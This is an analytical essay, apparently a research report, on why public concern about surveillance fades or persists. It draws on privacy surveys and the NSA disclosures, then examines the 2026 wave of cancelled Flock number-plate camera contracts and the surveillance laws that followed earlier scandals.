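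The later survey supports the theory more strongly. By the same calculation, about 51 per cent of resigned people accepted the offer in 2022, compared with 34 per cent of the others. But half of those who accepted also believed in such exchanges, so many shoppers must have been both resigned and willing to trade.

The rise in resignation from 58 to 74 per cent may partly reflect changes in method. Between the two surveys, the question changed from whether people had "come to accept" that they had little control to whether they had "come to believe" it, which is easier to agree with if you are still angry. The second survey was also mostly online, and people may answer differently without an interviewer. The definition of resignation is also broad, because someone who wants control and thinks they have little counts as resigned even if they use every privacy tool available. If 91 per cent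 of people want control and 79 per cent think they have little, at least 70 per cent must hold both views.

Knowing more did not protect people from feeling powerless. In 2015, those who understood marketers' practices best were more likely to be resigned. In 2022 the difference was small. About 77 per cent of those who passed a test on the subject were resigned, compared with 74 per cent of those who failed. Disclosure may therefore fail to produce resistance, because people who learn how extensive the monitoring is may conclude that they cannot escape it.

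Resigned people may still want political action, however. In 2022, 79 per cent of Americans said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information. With 74 per cent resigned, many people must have held both views. Their pessimism seems to be about what they can do by themselves. If so, a law that promised real control could attract support from people whose everyday behaviour suggests indifference.

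### Surveillance realism

Those surveys were about companies. The nearest equivalent for government monitoring is *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (Dencik and Cable, 2017), a British study of how people responded to the Snowden documents. It used ten focus groups, held between February and August 2015, with 52 people in all. The groups differed in age, income, ethnicity and region, and included students in Cardiff, pensioners in Manchester and high earners in London. To avoid attracting people with strong opinions, the researchers told participants only that the discussion would be about digital media.

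Most participants knew little about Snowden two years after the first disclosures, and some confused him with Chelsea Manning or Julian Assange. After reading a summary of the events, they generally approved of the leaks and felt uneasy about the monitoring. Hardly anyone had used encryption or Tor, because they thought these were inconvenient, too difficult or meant for people with something to hide. In every group, people described surveillance as everywhere and beyond their control. One young man in Cardiff said it was "just going to happen", and a woman in London thought it was too late to resist because phones, bank cards and travel cards already recorded so much.

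Dencik and Cable describe this as "resignation, not consent". They call the wider condition "surveillance realism", after the cultural theorist Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable. On this view, people are uneasy about mass surveillance but cannot picture a society without it, so they adjust their privacy settings and watch what they say.

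The researchers also interviewed 11 activists from groups such as Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress and the Stop the War Coalition, most of whom did not specialise in digital rights. These activists knew about police infiltration of British protest groups and were more critical of the state, yet the disclosures had changed little about how they worked. This suggests that ignorance and timidity do not explain the public's silence. An anti-arms campaigner thought Snowden had only confirmed what people already suspected. Several activists reasoned that they had nothing to hide, and some worried that encryption would make their organisations less open to new members. They supported campaigns against surveillance but left the work to specialists.

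This helps explain how monitoring can continue despite widespread unease. If even experienced campaigners treat surveillance as a matter for experts, few people will keep up the pressure after news coverage fades. The activists' lack of surprise also suggests that disclosures have less effect on people who already expected the worst.

The focus groups are weaker evidence that resignation is the main reason for public silence. Many participants also said that surveillance was justified to prevent terrorism or crime. Dencik and Cable treat such remarks as part of the process that makes monitoring seem normal, but some participants may have meant what they said. Participants also moved between discussing governments, companies and employers, so their sense of powerlessness may have come largely from their dealings with companies. Because each group met only once, the study can't show whether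 anyone had been more worried, or more hopeful, in 2013.

A national average would not show the different ways people respond. Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that some people give up, some avoid online services altogether, and most choose a few things to worry about and ignore the rest.

### The privacy panic cycle

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, offers a more optimistic explanation in *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015). It argues that dire warnings about new technologies routinely fail to come true, but people forget this and are alarmed again when the next technology arrives. ITIF considers these unfounded fears harmful because they slow the adoption of useful products and lead governments to adopt bad policies.

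ITIF (2015) divides the cycle into four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people use the technology and few worry about it. "Rising Panic" begins when privacy campaigners raise the alarm, and grows as journalists and politicians join in. In "Deflating Fears", people discover that the technology is not hurting them, and by "Moving On", they have largely forgotten the controversy. The examples run from the portable Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones.

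In ITIF's account, concern rises and falls much as it does in Downs's issue-attention cycle, but it declines for almost the opposite reason. Downs thought people lost interest when they realised how much a solution would cost, whereas ITIF thinks they lose interest because there was never much of a problem.

People do tend to fear new things more than familiar ones, as Slaw's *Privacy Panic Cycle*, a sceptical comment on the report, accepts. Most people also have little experience of being harmed. Bob Briscoe, a communications researcher, told CNN that people become complacent because they have given up information countless times and rarely had a problem.

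ITIF's evidence that fear declines is thin, though. *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015) illustrates the cycle with a chart of the number of articles about privacy and RFID, the radio tags that identify goods and cards at short range. The number of articles measures press attention, and a fall in it does not establish that anyone was reassured.

Online tracking is a better test because it is old enough for the cycle to have finished. Netscape introduced cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, in 1994. If experience had reassured people, few should still have been worried by 2022, but Turow and colleagues found that 80 per cent thought that what companies knew about their online behaviour could hurt them. In 2015, 72 per cent had disagreed with the statement that such knowledge could not hurt them. Almost everyone had adopted the technology but most still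 feared it, which fits resignation much better than reassurance.

ITIF could reply that acceptance is still coming. When Pew published a survey on privacy in January 2016, ITIF (2016) argued that it showed only that consumers needed time to accept new technology. *Panic in privacy city*, the New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's blog post explaining the cycle, also notes that "micro panics" can interrupt the decline. But if high worry can be explained as an early stage, low worry as a late one, and renewed worry as a micro panic, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

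The claim that the feared harms never arrive also overlooks that alarm can prevent the harm it warns about. ITIF points out that seven in ten consumers said privacy concerns would stop them using Google Glass, a camera worn like spectacles, and that the product was later discontinued. The absence of mass covert filming with Google Glass is therefore weak evidence about whether the fear was reasonable. ITIF also complains that public opposition delayed other technologies, but the opposition also delayed any harm they might have done.

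The other weakness matters more for government surveillance. A shopper may notice if a loyalty card does her no harm, but someone watched by a secret programme usually cannot tell whether it is harming them. Harm may also come long after the information was collected. Briscoe gives the example of McCarthyism, the persecution of suspected communists in the United States in the 1950s, and worries that a future government could use old records in ways nobody expected.

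The timing of the Snowden episode also counts against ITIF's explanation, because attention faded too soon for people to have learned from experience that the NSA's programmes were harmless.

### Fear of attack

Dencik and Cable's participants mentioned terrorism most readily as a justification for surveillance, and polls suggest that attacks make people more willing to accept it. In mid-September 2001, Pew found that 55 per cent of Americans thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later the figure was 40 per cent.

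Some of the effect wore off much sooner. Gallup asked whether the government should take all steps necessary to prevent terrorism, even if that meant violating basic civil liberties. In January 2002, 47 per cent said yes, but by September 33 per cent did. The two questions are not equivalent, since "violating" liberties sounds worse than giving some up. Still, Gallup's figures took months to fall, whereas attention to an event usually falls within days or weeks.

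Fear can rise without an attack at home. In July 2013, Pew found that 47 per cent of Americans were more worried that anti-terrorism policies restricted civil liberties, while 35 per cent were more worried that the policies did not do enough to protect the country. By September 2014, when the Islamic State had seized much of northern Iraq and murdered American hostages on video, 50 per cent were more worried about protection and 35 per cent about liberties. In December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, the figures were 56 per cent for protection and 28 per cent for liberties. Of the 21-point rise in worry about protection, 15 points came before the 2015 attacks.

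These polls cannot isolate the effect of fear, because other things changed between them. Experiments can partly isolate it, but Pew's 2013 experiment tested a justification rather than fear. Mentioning anti-terrorism efforts raised support for surveillance, but someone may consider terrorism a good reason for surveillance without feeling personally threatened. A single interview also cannot show how long the effect lasts.

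Fear of attack does not explain why attention faded in the summer of 2013. The Boston Marathon bombing happened before the disclosures, and no comparable attack in the United States followed them that summer. Fear better explains why worry about civil liberties later lost ground to worry about the Islamic State, a shift that could weaken support for the NSA's critics even if the agency remained just as intrusive.

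### Changing places

Many Americans judge surveillance partly by who is president. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, a Republican, 75 per cent of Republicans but just over a third of Democrats found it acceptable for the NSA to investigate suspected terrorists by monitoring some Americans' communications without warrants. The New York Times had revealed the practice shortly before. In June 2013, with Barack Obama in office, Pew found that 64 per cent of Democrats but only 52 per cent of Republicans considered the NSA's tracking of phone records acceptable.

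The national figure rose only from 51 to 56 per cent in seven years, because opposite shifts in the two parties largely cancelled out. Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought that Americans had hardly changed their minds.

The 2006 poll question was about a programme of listening to calls and reading emails without court approval, while the 2013 question was about secret court orders for the phone records of millions of people. Court approval probably made the later programme more acceptable, and its scale probably made it less so. Either difference could have moved both parties in the same direction. Wording alone is less likely to have moved them in opposite directions, unless Democrats cared far more than Republicans about the role of the courts.

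Partisan shifts in concern may help surveillance persist. When a party wins the presidency, some of its supporters stop objecting to powers they opposed under the previous president. The other party's supporters begin to object, but their party has just lost control of the executive branch. Overall concern can stay much the same while the people who feel it most are usually supporters of the party out of power.

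Party loyalty does not always sustain support for surveillance, however. In the months after June 2013, approval of the NSA's data collection fell at least as much among Democrats as among Republicans, even though Obama, a Democrat, was president.

The pattern partly reversed under the next two presidents. Pew asked people in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, and in 2023, under Joe Biden, whether they were worried about how the government used the data it collected about them. The share of Republicans who were worried rose from 63 to 77 per cent. The share of Democrats hardly changed, although a president of their own party had taken office. Some Republicans may have been reacting to the pandemic or to the investigations of Trump rather than simply to a Democratic president.

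If concern depends on which party holds the White House, Republicans should have become less worried about surveillance after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Democrats more worried. The fairest test would compare answers to the same survey question from before and after the change. Votes in Congress on Section 702 are a poor substitute because members also bargain over unrelated matters. It is plausible that the parties fully switched positions again, but this is not established, given that Democrats' views barely changed between 2019 and 2023.

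### Who is watching

Party is one of several clues people use to decide whether they can trust an agency. In Pew's July 2013 poll, people who suspected the government of using the data for more than terrorism investigations were far less likely than others to approve of the programme.

Concern also depends on people's experience. Young Muslim women in one of Dencik and Cable's groups were more critical than most participants because they believed that the government was singling out Muslims. One of them had been afraid to search for information about the Islamic State in case the authorities thought she planned to go to Syria. A Muslim student may have more reason than a white pensioner to fear how an analyst will interpret their searches, even if both are subject to the same interception programme.

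The Helsinki study provides some evidence that trust can be changed. CNN reports that Oulasvirta and colleagues reduced the threat participants perceived, without changing the cameras, by telling them who was monitoring them and why. Participants were most afraid that their footage might reach other people, particularly the authorities, friends or employers, or that someone might edit it to misrepresent them.

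An intelligence agency cannot easily offer the same reassurance, because it keeps its operations secret and can only speak for the people who run it now. The records may outlast those people, so a citizen who accepted a database because she trusted one government may find that the next one has inherited her records.

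## Why did opposition to number-plate cameras keep growing?

Opposition kept growing because reports of misuse kept appearing and residents could act on them locally. Local officials approve most American number-plate readers, so a council, sheriff or police chief can usually cancel the contract. Cancellations of contracts with Flock Safety, the largest supplier, began to build up in 2025 and surged in August and September 2026, then slowed in October but continued into December. In 2013, by comparison, most of the extra attention to surveillance disappeared within five weeks.

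### What the cameras record

A number-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, and software reads the plate. Flock's cameras also record features of the vehicle and the time and place of the sighting (Percival, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, 2026). The system can alert officers to a passing vehicle on a watch list, such as one reported stolen, and officers can search past records for a plate. One sighting reveals little, but *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, notes that networked cameras can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks.

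According to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), agencies can search camera data from other communities that take part in the network. League City, a Houston suburb, has 55 cameras, and its police made about 200 searches a month, but more than 400 agencies could use its records. Bridgewater, a small town in Virginia, cancelled its contract after the media revealed that police across the country had searched its data millions of times. A council that approved cameras to find local car thieves could therefore also let distant police forces look up its residents' journeys.

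Flock says its cameras do not identify the people in a car or record continuously. But most cars have only a few regular drivers, so a record of a car's journeys is usually a record of somebody's movements.

### From Austin to the August surge

In June 2025 Austin, Texas, let its contract with the camera company Flock lapse after more than 30 community groups campaigned against renewal, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. That August the village of Scarsdale, New York, ended its contract after more than 450 residents signed a petition (King, 2025). Oak Park and Evanston, two suburbs of Chicago, cancelled theirs after a state investigation into data sharing. Ten more places followed in December, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which accused Flock of a "breach of trust".

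Most of these dates come from a database of cancelled contracts kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers. The database lists between four and eight cancellations a month for the first half of 2026. Some votes were lopsided, such as the 32 to 1 vote by the board of Dane County, Wisconsin, to remove the funding. The council in South Portland, Maine, voted 4 to 2 in June. One councillor there called the cameras an excellent tool in the hands of the city's own police but objected to what Flock did with the data (The Maine Wire, 2026).

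In July the Los Angeles Police Department announced that it would not renew its contract with Flock because the terms gave the company ownership of the data. Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, connects the decision with a city inspector general's audit, which alleged that in two months the department had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. The department was still negotiating with Flock in early September, so it objected at least partly to the terms rather than the technology.

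Reports of officers misusing the system multiplied that summer. On August 2, The Washington Post published an investigation into officers who had used the cameras to spy on former partners. That same month, according to ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026), authorities in Kentucky arrested an officer accused of tracking his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times, and the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over alleged misuse. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faced 100 felony charges.

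Hundreds of people protested outside Flock's annual conference in Atlanta in mid-August, and the city's mayor ordered a 30-day review. Then two Republican governors turned against the cameras. On August 28 Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. The next day, the Texas Tribune reported that a state agency had secretly used $30 million from a car insurance tax to pay for them. In Florida, Ron DeSantis warned of a "digital AI surveillance state", and on August 31 the state's transport department banned all plate readers, whoever made them, from state highways.

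The issue soon entered the midterm campaign. PBS News' *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026) reports that the candidates for governor in Wisconsin wanted to limit the cameras and those in Pennsylvania supported a ban. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed safeguards, while Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley proposed a ban.

On November 3 League City held an advisory vote on whether its police should keep using the cameras. In the unofficial count, 25,436 voters (54 per cent) were against and 21,673 were in favour, with some results from one of the city's two counties still to come. The council had promised to respect the result and to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certification. *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Spurs, 2026) reported the day after the vote that the city was moving to end the programme.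 Voters in York, Maine, approved a measure that removed the town's plate readers and required a public vote before it could install new surveillance technology.

In an article for EFF, *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, Lipton (2026) wrote that voters had "overwhelmingly" rejected number-plate cameras. That overstates the result in League City, where 46 per cent wanted to keep them. Two towns are also too few to represent the country, especially since York voted on the question only because residents had petitioned for it.

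### Why the counts differ

By early September news organisations were giving very different totals for the same backlash.

| Source | Period | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 2026, up to about August 9 | More than 50 |
| Secure Justice | August 2026 | 90 or more |
| Secure Justice | January to late August 2026 | 165 |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284 |

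The main reason is that ABC News cited Politico's figure on September 1 as the total "so far this year", but Politico had published it on August 9, before most of the August cancellations. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland that publishes a *Flock Termination Tracker*, had counted about 75 in 2026 before August began (165 minus 90). The Institute for Justice lists 58 for the same seven months. Both counts are reasonably close to Politico's "more than 50".

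Definitions explain some of the remaining difference. Politico included cameras that local governments had deactivated, while the Institute for Justice leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. The Institute's list also has small errors, as it lists both Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, twice and dates South Portland's vote to 2025 instead of 2026.

Some of the entries also do not represent independent decisions. Five of the 89 for September are Wisconsin agencies that announced their withdrawal together. Nine others cite the loss of state funding or permits in Texas and Florida. State action directly accounts for only about a tenth of that month's cancellations, though it may have encouraged others.

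Flock's spokesperson, Courtney Terlecki, told reporters that more than 5,000 communities used the company's products and that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. If the customer count is right, the 214 places that had left since 2021 equalled about 4 per cent of Flock's current customers. The ten-to-one claim is harder to assess because Flock did not disclose how many customers it had gained. Ten new cities for each of the 165 cancellations would be 1,650, about a third of the communities it serves. Terlecki may have been counting only contracts that ran out, whereas the Institute for Justice classes most cancellations as early terminations.

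### What the polls found

Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) reports a survey that the polling firm Global Strategy Group conducted from September 10 to 14 among 1,000 registered voters, with extra interviews among minority groups. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises campaigners on how to present issues. Sixty-one per cent of respondents had heard about the cameras, compared with 48 per cent who had heard about cuts due the following year to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Sixty-two per cent were concerned about the use of the cameras. The figure was 70 per cent among independents, 66 per cent among Democrats and 55 per cent among Republicans.

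Voters opposed police use of the cameras by 23 points, with 17 per cent unsure, which implies about 53 per cent against and 30 per cent in favour. Republicans who identified with Donald Trump's MAGA movement were the only political group to favour the cameras, by 46 to 40 per cent. Trump had said he liked the technology because it helped the police.

Slightly more people were concerned than had heard of the cameras, so at least a few must have formed their view during the interview. One of Navigator's questions was also loaded. Fifty-five per cent agreed that fighting crime did not justify gathering data on millions of innocent people or keeping everybody under "constant surveillance", but few people would endorse cameras described that way.

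TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reported another large survey that September, in which 47 per cent of the public opposed the cameras. TechRadar described this as most Americans, though it is less than half. The two polls' results may differ because Navigator asked only registered voters, or because the polls asked different questions.

The League City vote is a useful check on the polls because voters had to turn out and had heard both sides. Of the Navigator respondents who took a side, about 64 per cent opposed the cameras, ten points more than in League City. The ballot question mentioned "law enforcement purposes", which may have raised support for the cameras, as mentioning anti-terrorism raised support for NSA surveillance in Pew's 2013 experiment. League City is also only one suburb, and its voters may differ from the country as a whole.

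Neither poll shows that opinion changed, because neither repeated a question from before the surge. The evidence that opposition grew comes from what people did, such as protesting, petitioning and persuading officials to cancel contracts. People may have disliked the cameras for years without a reason or an opportunity to object.

### Sight of the camera was not enough

The visibility of Flock's cameras cannot by itself explain the sudden rise in cancelled contracts. Flock has been in business since 2017, and its cameras stand on poles beside public roads. Drivers could see them just as easily in 2024, when hardly any towns were cancelling. The number of cameras did grow over the years, but it did not quadruple between July and August 2026, as cancellations did.

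The cameras' visibility probably mattered more once people had another reason to object. A driver who had read about misuse was reminded of it every day when passing a camera. People can also attack the cameras. NPR found that people had vandalised Flock cameras in at least 36 states, sometimes with saws and guns. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew the contract after thieves took half the county's cameras.

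Public maps helped people see how large the camera network was. Volunteers for DeFlock, a mapping project, have located more than 135,000 plate readers across the country, about four-fifths of them made by Flock. A driver who notices one camera can look up the others along her route to work. Campaign sites also suggest ways to act. DeFlock The USA's *When Voters Get a Say, Surveillance Tech Loses* (2026) directs readers from its map to public meetings and records requests. In Harrisonburg, Virginia, the council voted unanimously to cancel its contract after members of a local DeFlock group spoke. But places with an active group may already have been the most hostile to the cameras, so such cases do not show how much the maps contributed.

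### Victims with names

The reports of misuse fit the timing of the surge much better. Many people had seen only the cameras until these reports showed them the system's consequences. A woman whose former partner looks up her car is easier to imagine than an analyst searching phone records. In Guo and Kostka's experiment in China, readers similarly objected more to surveillance of a particular character than to surveillance of everyone.

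Police searches also leave records that auditors and journalists can examine. Investigators in Kentucky used such records to count an officer's searches, and Chandler, Arizona, dropped its contract after an audit of them revealed misuse. Verizon's customers had no comparable records in 2013.

EFF reports that successful campaigns began with documented harms instead of abstract privacy principles. Its research found that police used Flock's camera network to track Romani people with discriminatory search terms, monitor protesters and look for women seeking abortions. In Olympia, Washington, nearly 200 people attended a rally where campaigners answered the police department's claims point by point.

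When Navigator asked respondents to choose their top three concerns from a list of eight, a third chose the collection of information on people not suspected of a crime, and a third chose collection without consent. Only about a quarter chose the use of the data for stalking, with almost no difference between women and men. Stories of stalking may still have persuaded people that anyone's records could be abused, and so made them worry about their own. Opposition could also have led to more of these stories, because editors and auditors had more reason to look for misuse once the cameras became controversial.

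The summer's scandals do not easily explain the early cancellations, because Austin and Scarsdale acted a year earlier, over privacy and the lack of public consultation. Misuse therefore better explains why the opposition spread so fast in 2026 than how it started.

### Decisions within reach

The best explanation for why the anger lasted is that residents could get camera contracts ended through local government, which was not possible with the NSA's phone programme. In Davidson County, North Carolina, the commissioners ended the contract after 14 people spoke against the cameras at a hearing. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, approved a contract and unanimously rescinded it the next day. In Wylie, Texas, a petition from 700 residents preceded a unanimous vote against renewal.

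The theory of resignation would predict this growth in opposition, because residents had found a realistic way to resist. Each success also showed residents elsewhere that they could win, and EFF describes how one town's refusal made the next easier. Because councils met on different dates, their votes kept producing news, much as the staged release of Snowden's documents did.

Local control, like visibility, existed before the backlash, so it needed a trigger to produce opposition. In many places that control was also only potential. DeFlock The USA points out that most number-plate camera systems never go to a public vote and often start operating with little debate. Residents could still influence the outcome because the contracts had end dates and officials cared what local voters thought.

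Downs thought that people lose interest when they realise what a solution would cost, but a town that drops its cameras usually saves money. Officials in Itasca County, Minnesota, called theirs "easy money to cut". Statesboro Herald's *With council approval, Statesboro Police Dept renews its Flock camera contract* (2026) reports that the Georgia city agreed to pay almost $1.15 million over five years for 54 cameras and other features. If fewer cameras mean fewer solved crimes, residents do lose something, but few will be able to tell which crimes the cameras would have solved.

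### Immigration enforcement and distrust of AI

Fear that federal immigration agents would use local cameras seems to have mattered more in the early cancellations than in the surge. Five of the Institute for Justice's 36 short summaries of cancellations from January to June 2026 mention federal access or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Woodburn, Oregon, for example, ended its contract after an audit revealed ICE access. Only one of the 175 summaries for August and September mentions either.

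The summaries are brief and probably understate concern about immigration enforcement. The entry for Albany, California, mentions only that the city let its Flock contract expire and voted against a replacement, but *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reported that immigration was a particular concern there. In Navigator's poll, 29 per cent of Hispanic voters included sharing data with agencies such as ICE among their main worries. But fear of immigration enforcement does not easily explain why Republican governors and rural sheriffs joined the opposition.

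Distrust of AI has a wider political reach, and analysts told ABC News that it had deepened unease about the cameras. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that AI makes it practical to search huge collections of images. He said that Flock's system could search for keywords and people, and that Border Patrol used AI to pick out "suspicious" driving patterns. A camera that looks the same as before can therefore reveal much more than it once did.

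AI looks more like an aggravating factor in the opposition than its cause. Among the Institute for Justice's 30 summaries for October, only one, for Avon, Colorado, mentions AI. Twelve refer to residents' objections or public trust, four to money, and three to misuse or a wrongful arrest. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reported that on the day of the League City vote, voters elsewhere favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Although both results fit a general suspicion of the technology industry, the much narrower result in League City suggests that voters did not treat the two questions alike, and people also oppose data centres because of electricity, water and land use.

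The mixture of concerns probably helped the movement survive. A Democrat worried about deportations and a Republican worried about government tracking could both vote to cancel the cameras. Unlike much of the earlier concern about the NSA, the opposition did not depend on which party held the White House.

### The police case and Flock's response

Police value the cameras because they can quickly find a vehicle when its plate is the only lead. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025. League City's mayor, Nick Long, cited the recovery of a missing 15-year-old and told the council that the cameras "definitely work, and they definitely have privacy concerns". The Pulse of NH's *Referendum On Flock Cameras In York. Maine* reports that York police also credited the cameras with helping in missing-person cases.

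Flock's figure counts investigations in which police used the cameras, not crimes police could not have solved without them. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without cameras, or track clearance rates after places cancel their cameras. Local experience varies. The sheriff of Bland County, Virginia, cited a low recovery rate for stolen vehicles when he stopped using the cameras, and Salida, Colorado, cancelled its cameras because of a lack of results.

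Police persuaded some councils to keep the cameras. Carrollton, Texas, renewed its contract for 82 cameras in September despite residents' objections (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract*). Oklahoma City had renewed its contract in August by five votes to three, after police disclosed two cases of misuse by officers (Frank, 2026, *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*). The council also imposed new oversight on the company for the first time (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*). Learning about misuse did not always lead officials to reject the cameras, and some asked for better rules instead.

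Flock changed its own rules too. By the start of September it had cut the default period for keeping data from 30 days to seven and introduced an "Evidence Mode" to preserve records for active investigations. The shorter period makes it harder to reconstruct a month of someone's journeys, but detectives who learn of a crime eight days later may find no records.

Deleting records after seven days does little to stop an officer who searches for the same person every few days, because each search shows the journeys recorded since the last one. Preventing that requires control over who may search and why. The Institute for Justice wants police to obtain a warrant. In Barnstable, Massachusetts, the council ended its contract by seven votes to three because new safeguards still "fell short".

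### Did cities simply change vendor?

Some cities changed suppliers but kept their plate readers, so drivers there may notice little difference. Austin dropped Flock but went on using plate readers through a contract with another company, Axon, and the Institute for Justice still includes it in its list of cancellations. Early in December 2026, Fresno, California, voted, with one condition, to keep its plate readers but buy them from a new supplier, according to DeFlock The USA's *Fresno Keeps License Plate Cameras, Switches Vendors* (2026).

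Other places rejected the technology itself. Albany, California, turned down a smaller system from Motorola. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon cameras, and Princeton, Texas, dropped both Flock and Motorola. Tempe, Arizona, said it would not look for another supplier. These examples suggest that the objection often went beyond one unpopular company. It is unclear how often places switched suppliers instead, because the Institute for Justice excludes known switches from its database.

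Cancelling a contract does not always end the monitoring. *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reported that some cameras stayed in service after communities cancelled their contracts, and that police departments resorted to unplugging or removing them. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but cameras belonging to other local governments remained in the city.

Cancellations can make the camera network less useful to the police forces that remain. Richmond, Virginia, decided in October not to renew its contract because, its mayor said, the system was "less useful" now that other local governments had left. Neighbouring Henrico County ended its contract the same month. Since most car journeys are short, losing a neighbour's cameras matters more to a police force than losing the same number in another state. Cancellations could therefore spread even among officials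 who don't object to the cameras.

### October to December 2026

The pace of cancellation fell sharply in October, by the Institute for Justice's count.

| Period in 2026 | Cancellations | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 36 | 0.2 |
| July | 22 | 0.7 |
| August | 86 | 2.8 |
| September | 89 | 3.0 |
| October 1–22 | 30 | 1.4 |

In late August Brian Hofer, the director of Secure Justice, said the trend had "gone parabolic" and predicted huge numbers if it continued for another year. By October the daily rate was less than half of September's, though still about seven times the average for the first half of the year. Some of the fall may be due to a delay in recording recent decisions. The towns where opposition was strongest may also have already cancelled, leaving those with more supportive residents or longer contracts.

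On November 3, *Two Rivers cancels Flock Safety contract* (2026), an issue of the daily surveillance news digest Crow's Nest, listed further decisions to end contracts in Two Rivers, Wisconsin; Taylor, Texas; and Renton, Washington. The digest had a regular section on Flock, so at least one specialised audience was still following the subject closely. But Ellensburg, Washington, renewed its contract later that month, according to DeFlock The USA.

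On December 2 the president of the city council in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would not renew its contract for Flock license plate readers when it expired on Christmas Day. Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026) attributes the decision to broken public trust and unresolved privacy concerns after a year of misuse allegations. In August reporters had revealed that police used the city's cameras in a 2025 search for a Texas woman who had had an abortion.

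Cancellations can lag behind public attention. A council may vote weeks after residents first complain, and a contract that officials decide in October not to renew may not expire until the following summer. Attention may therefore have peaked before September and fallen faster than the table suggests. The same delay can keep the issue under discussion, because officials must decide again each time a contract expires, whether or not the cameras are still in the national news.

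## What have periods of attention achieved in law?

Short periods of attention have led to lasting surveillance laws, but only where something else kept the issue active after most people had lost interest. In the 1970s, this was an investigating committee. After Snowden's disclosures, it was court cases, expiry dates in existing laws and, in Europe, a bill already under way. Not all of the resulting laws restricted surveillance, and one mainly gave existing practices clearer legal authority.

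Most of the extra attention to surveillance in 2013 disappeared within five weeks, but legislation took years.

| Law | First major disclosure | Final approval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (US) | December 1974 | October 1978 | 3 years 10 months |
| USA Freedom Act (US) | June 2013 | June 2015 | 2 years |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | June 2013 | April 2016 | Almost 3 years |
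| Investigatory Powers Act (UK) | June 2013 | November 2016 | About 3½ years |

### How rules outlast the interest behind them

Downs expected the laws and agencies created during a period of enthusiasm to outlast it. Peters and Hogwood tested whether government activity follows public interest, using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked people to name the country's most important problem. For each of 12 policy areas, they compared the decade when public concern was highest with the decade when the American federal government created, replaced or abolished the most organisations.

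Salience and reorganisation peaked in the same decade in seven of the 12 areas. In four others, including justice and the environment, reorganisation peaked a decade after salience. It peaked before salience only in social welfare. With five periods, chance alone would produce two or three matches, so seven is a fairly strong result. The link is weaker for the creation of entirely new bodies, which peaked before salience in three areas.

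Some of the agreement may arise because a war makes people name defence as the main problem and also makes the government create military agencies, whether or not officials are responding to opinion. For the early 1940s, Peters and Hogwood had to infer that defence came first, because Gallup often asked people to name the most important problem other than winning the war.

Peters and Hogwood also explain why agencies last. A new agency has a budget, staff and often clients with a right to be consulted, and the staff and clients would lose something if it closed. Its supporters no longer have to argue that the problem is the government's business. Governments therefore often replace an old body instead of abolishing it. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

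A statute has a similar advantage, because it stays in force until a legislature changes it. Limits on surveillance therefore remain after the public loses interest, but so do surveillance powers.

### The Church Committee and the 1978 Act

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in The New York Times that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists and other dissidents inside the United States. The following month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a committee of inquiry under Senator Frank Church. Over more than a year, the Church Committee documented how the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King Jr., how the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and how the NSA had received copies of international telegrams from the cable companies for decades.

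Public alarm made it hard for senators to refuse an inquiry. The inquiry had staff, access to secret files and the power to hold hearings, so it could keep producing news long after interest in Hersh's story would otherwise have faded. It also left a detailed public record for the people who drafted the law.

Legal uncertainty helped too. In 1972 the Supreme Court had ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds, but it left open the rule for foreign powers and their agents. Officials and telephone companies therefore had their own reasons to want a clear law. The executive branch also cooperated under presidents of both parties. Gerald Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, supported a bill in 1976, and Jimmy Carter signed the final Act in 1978.

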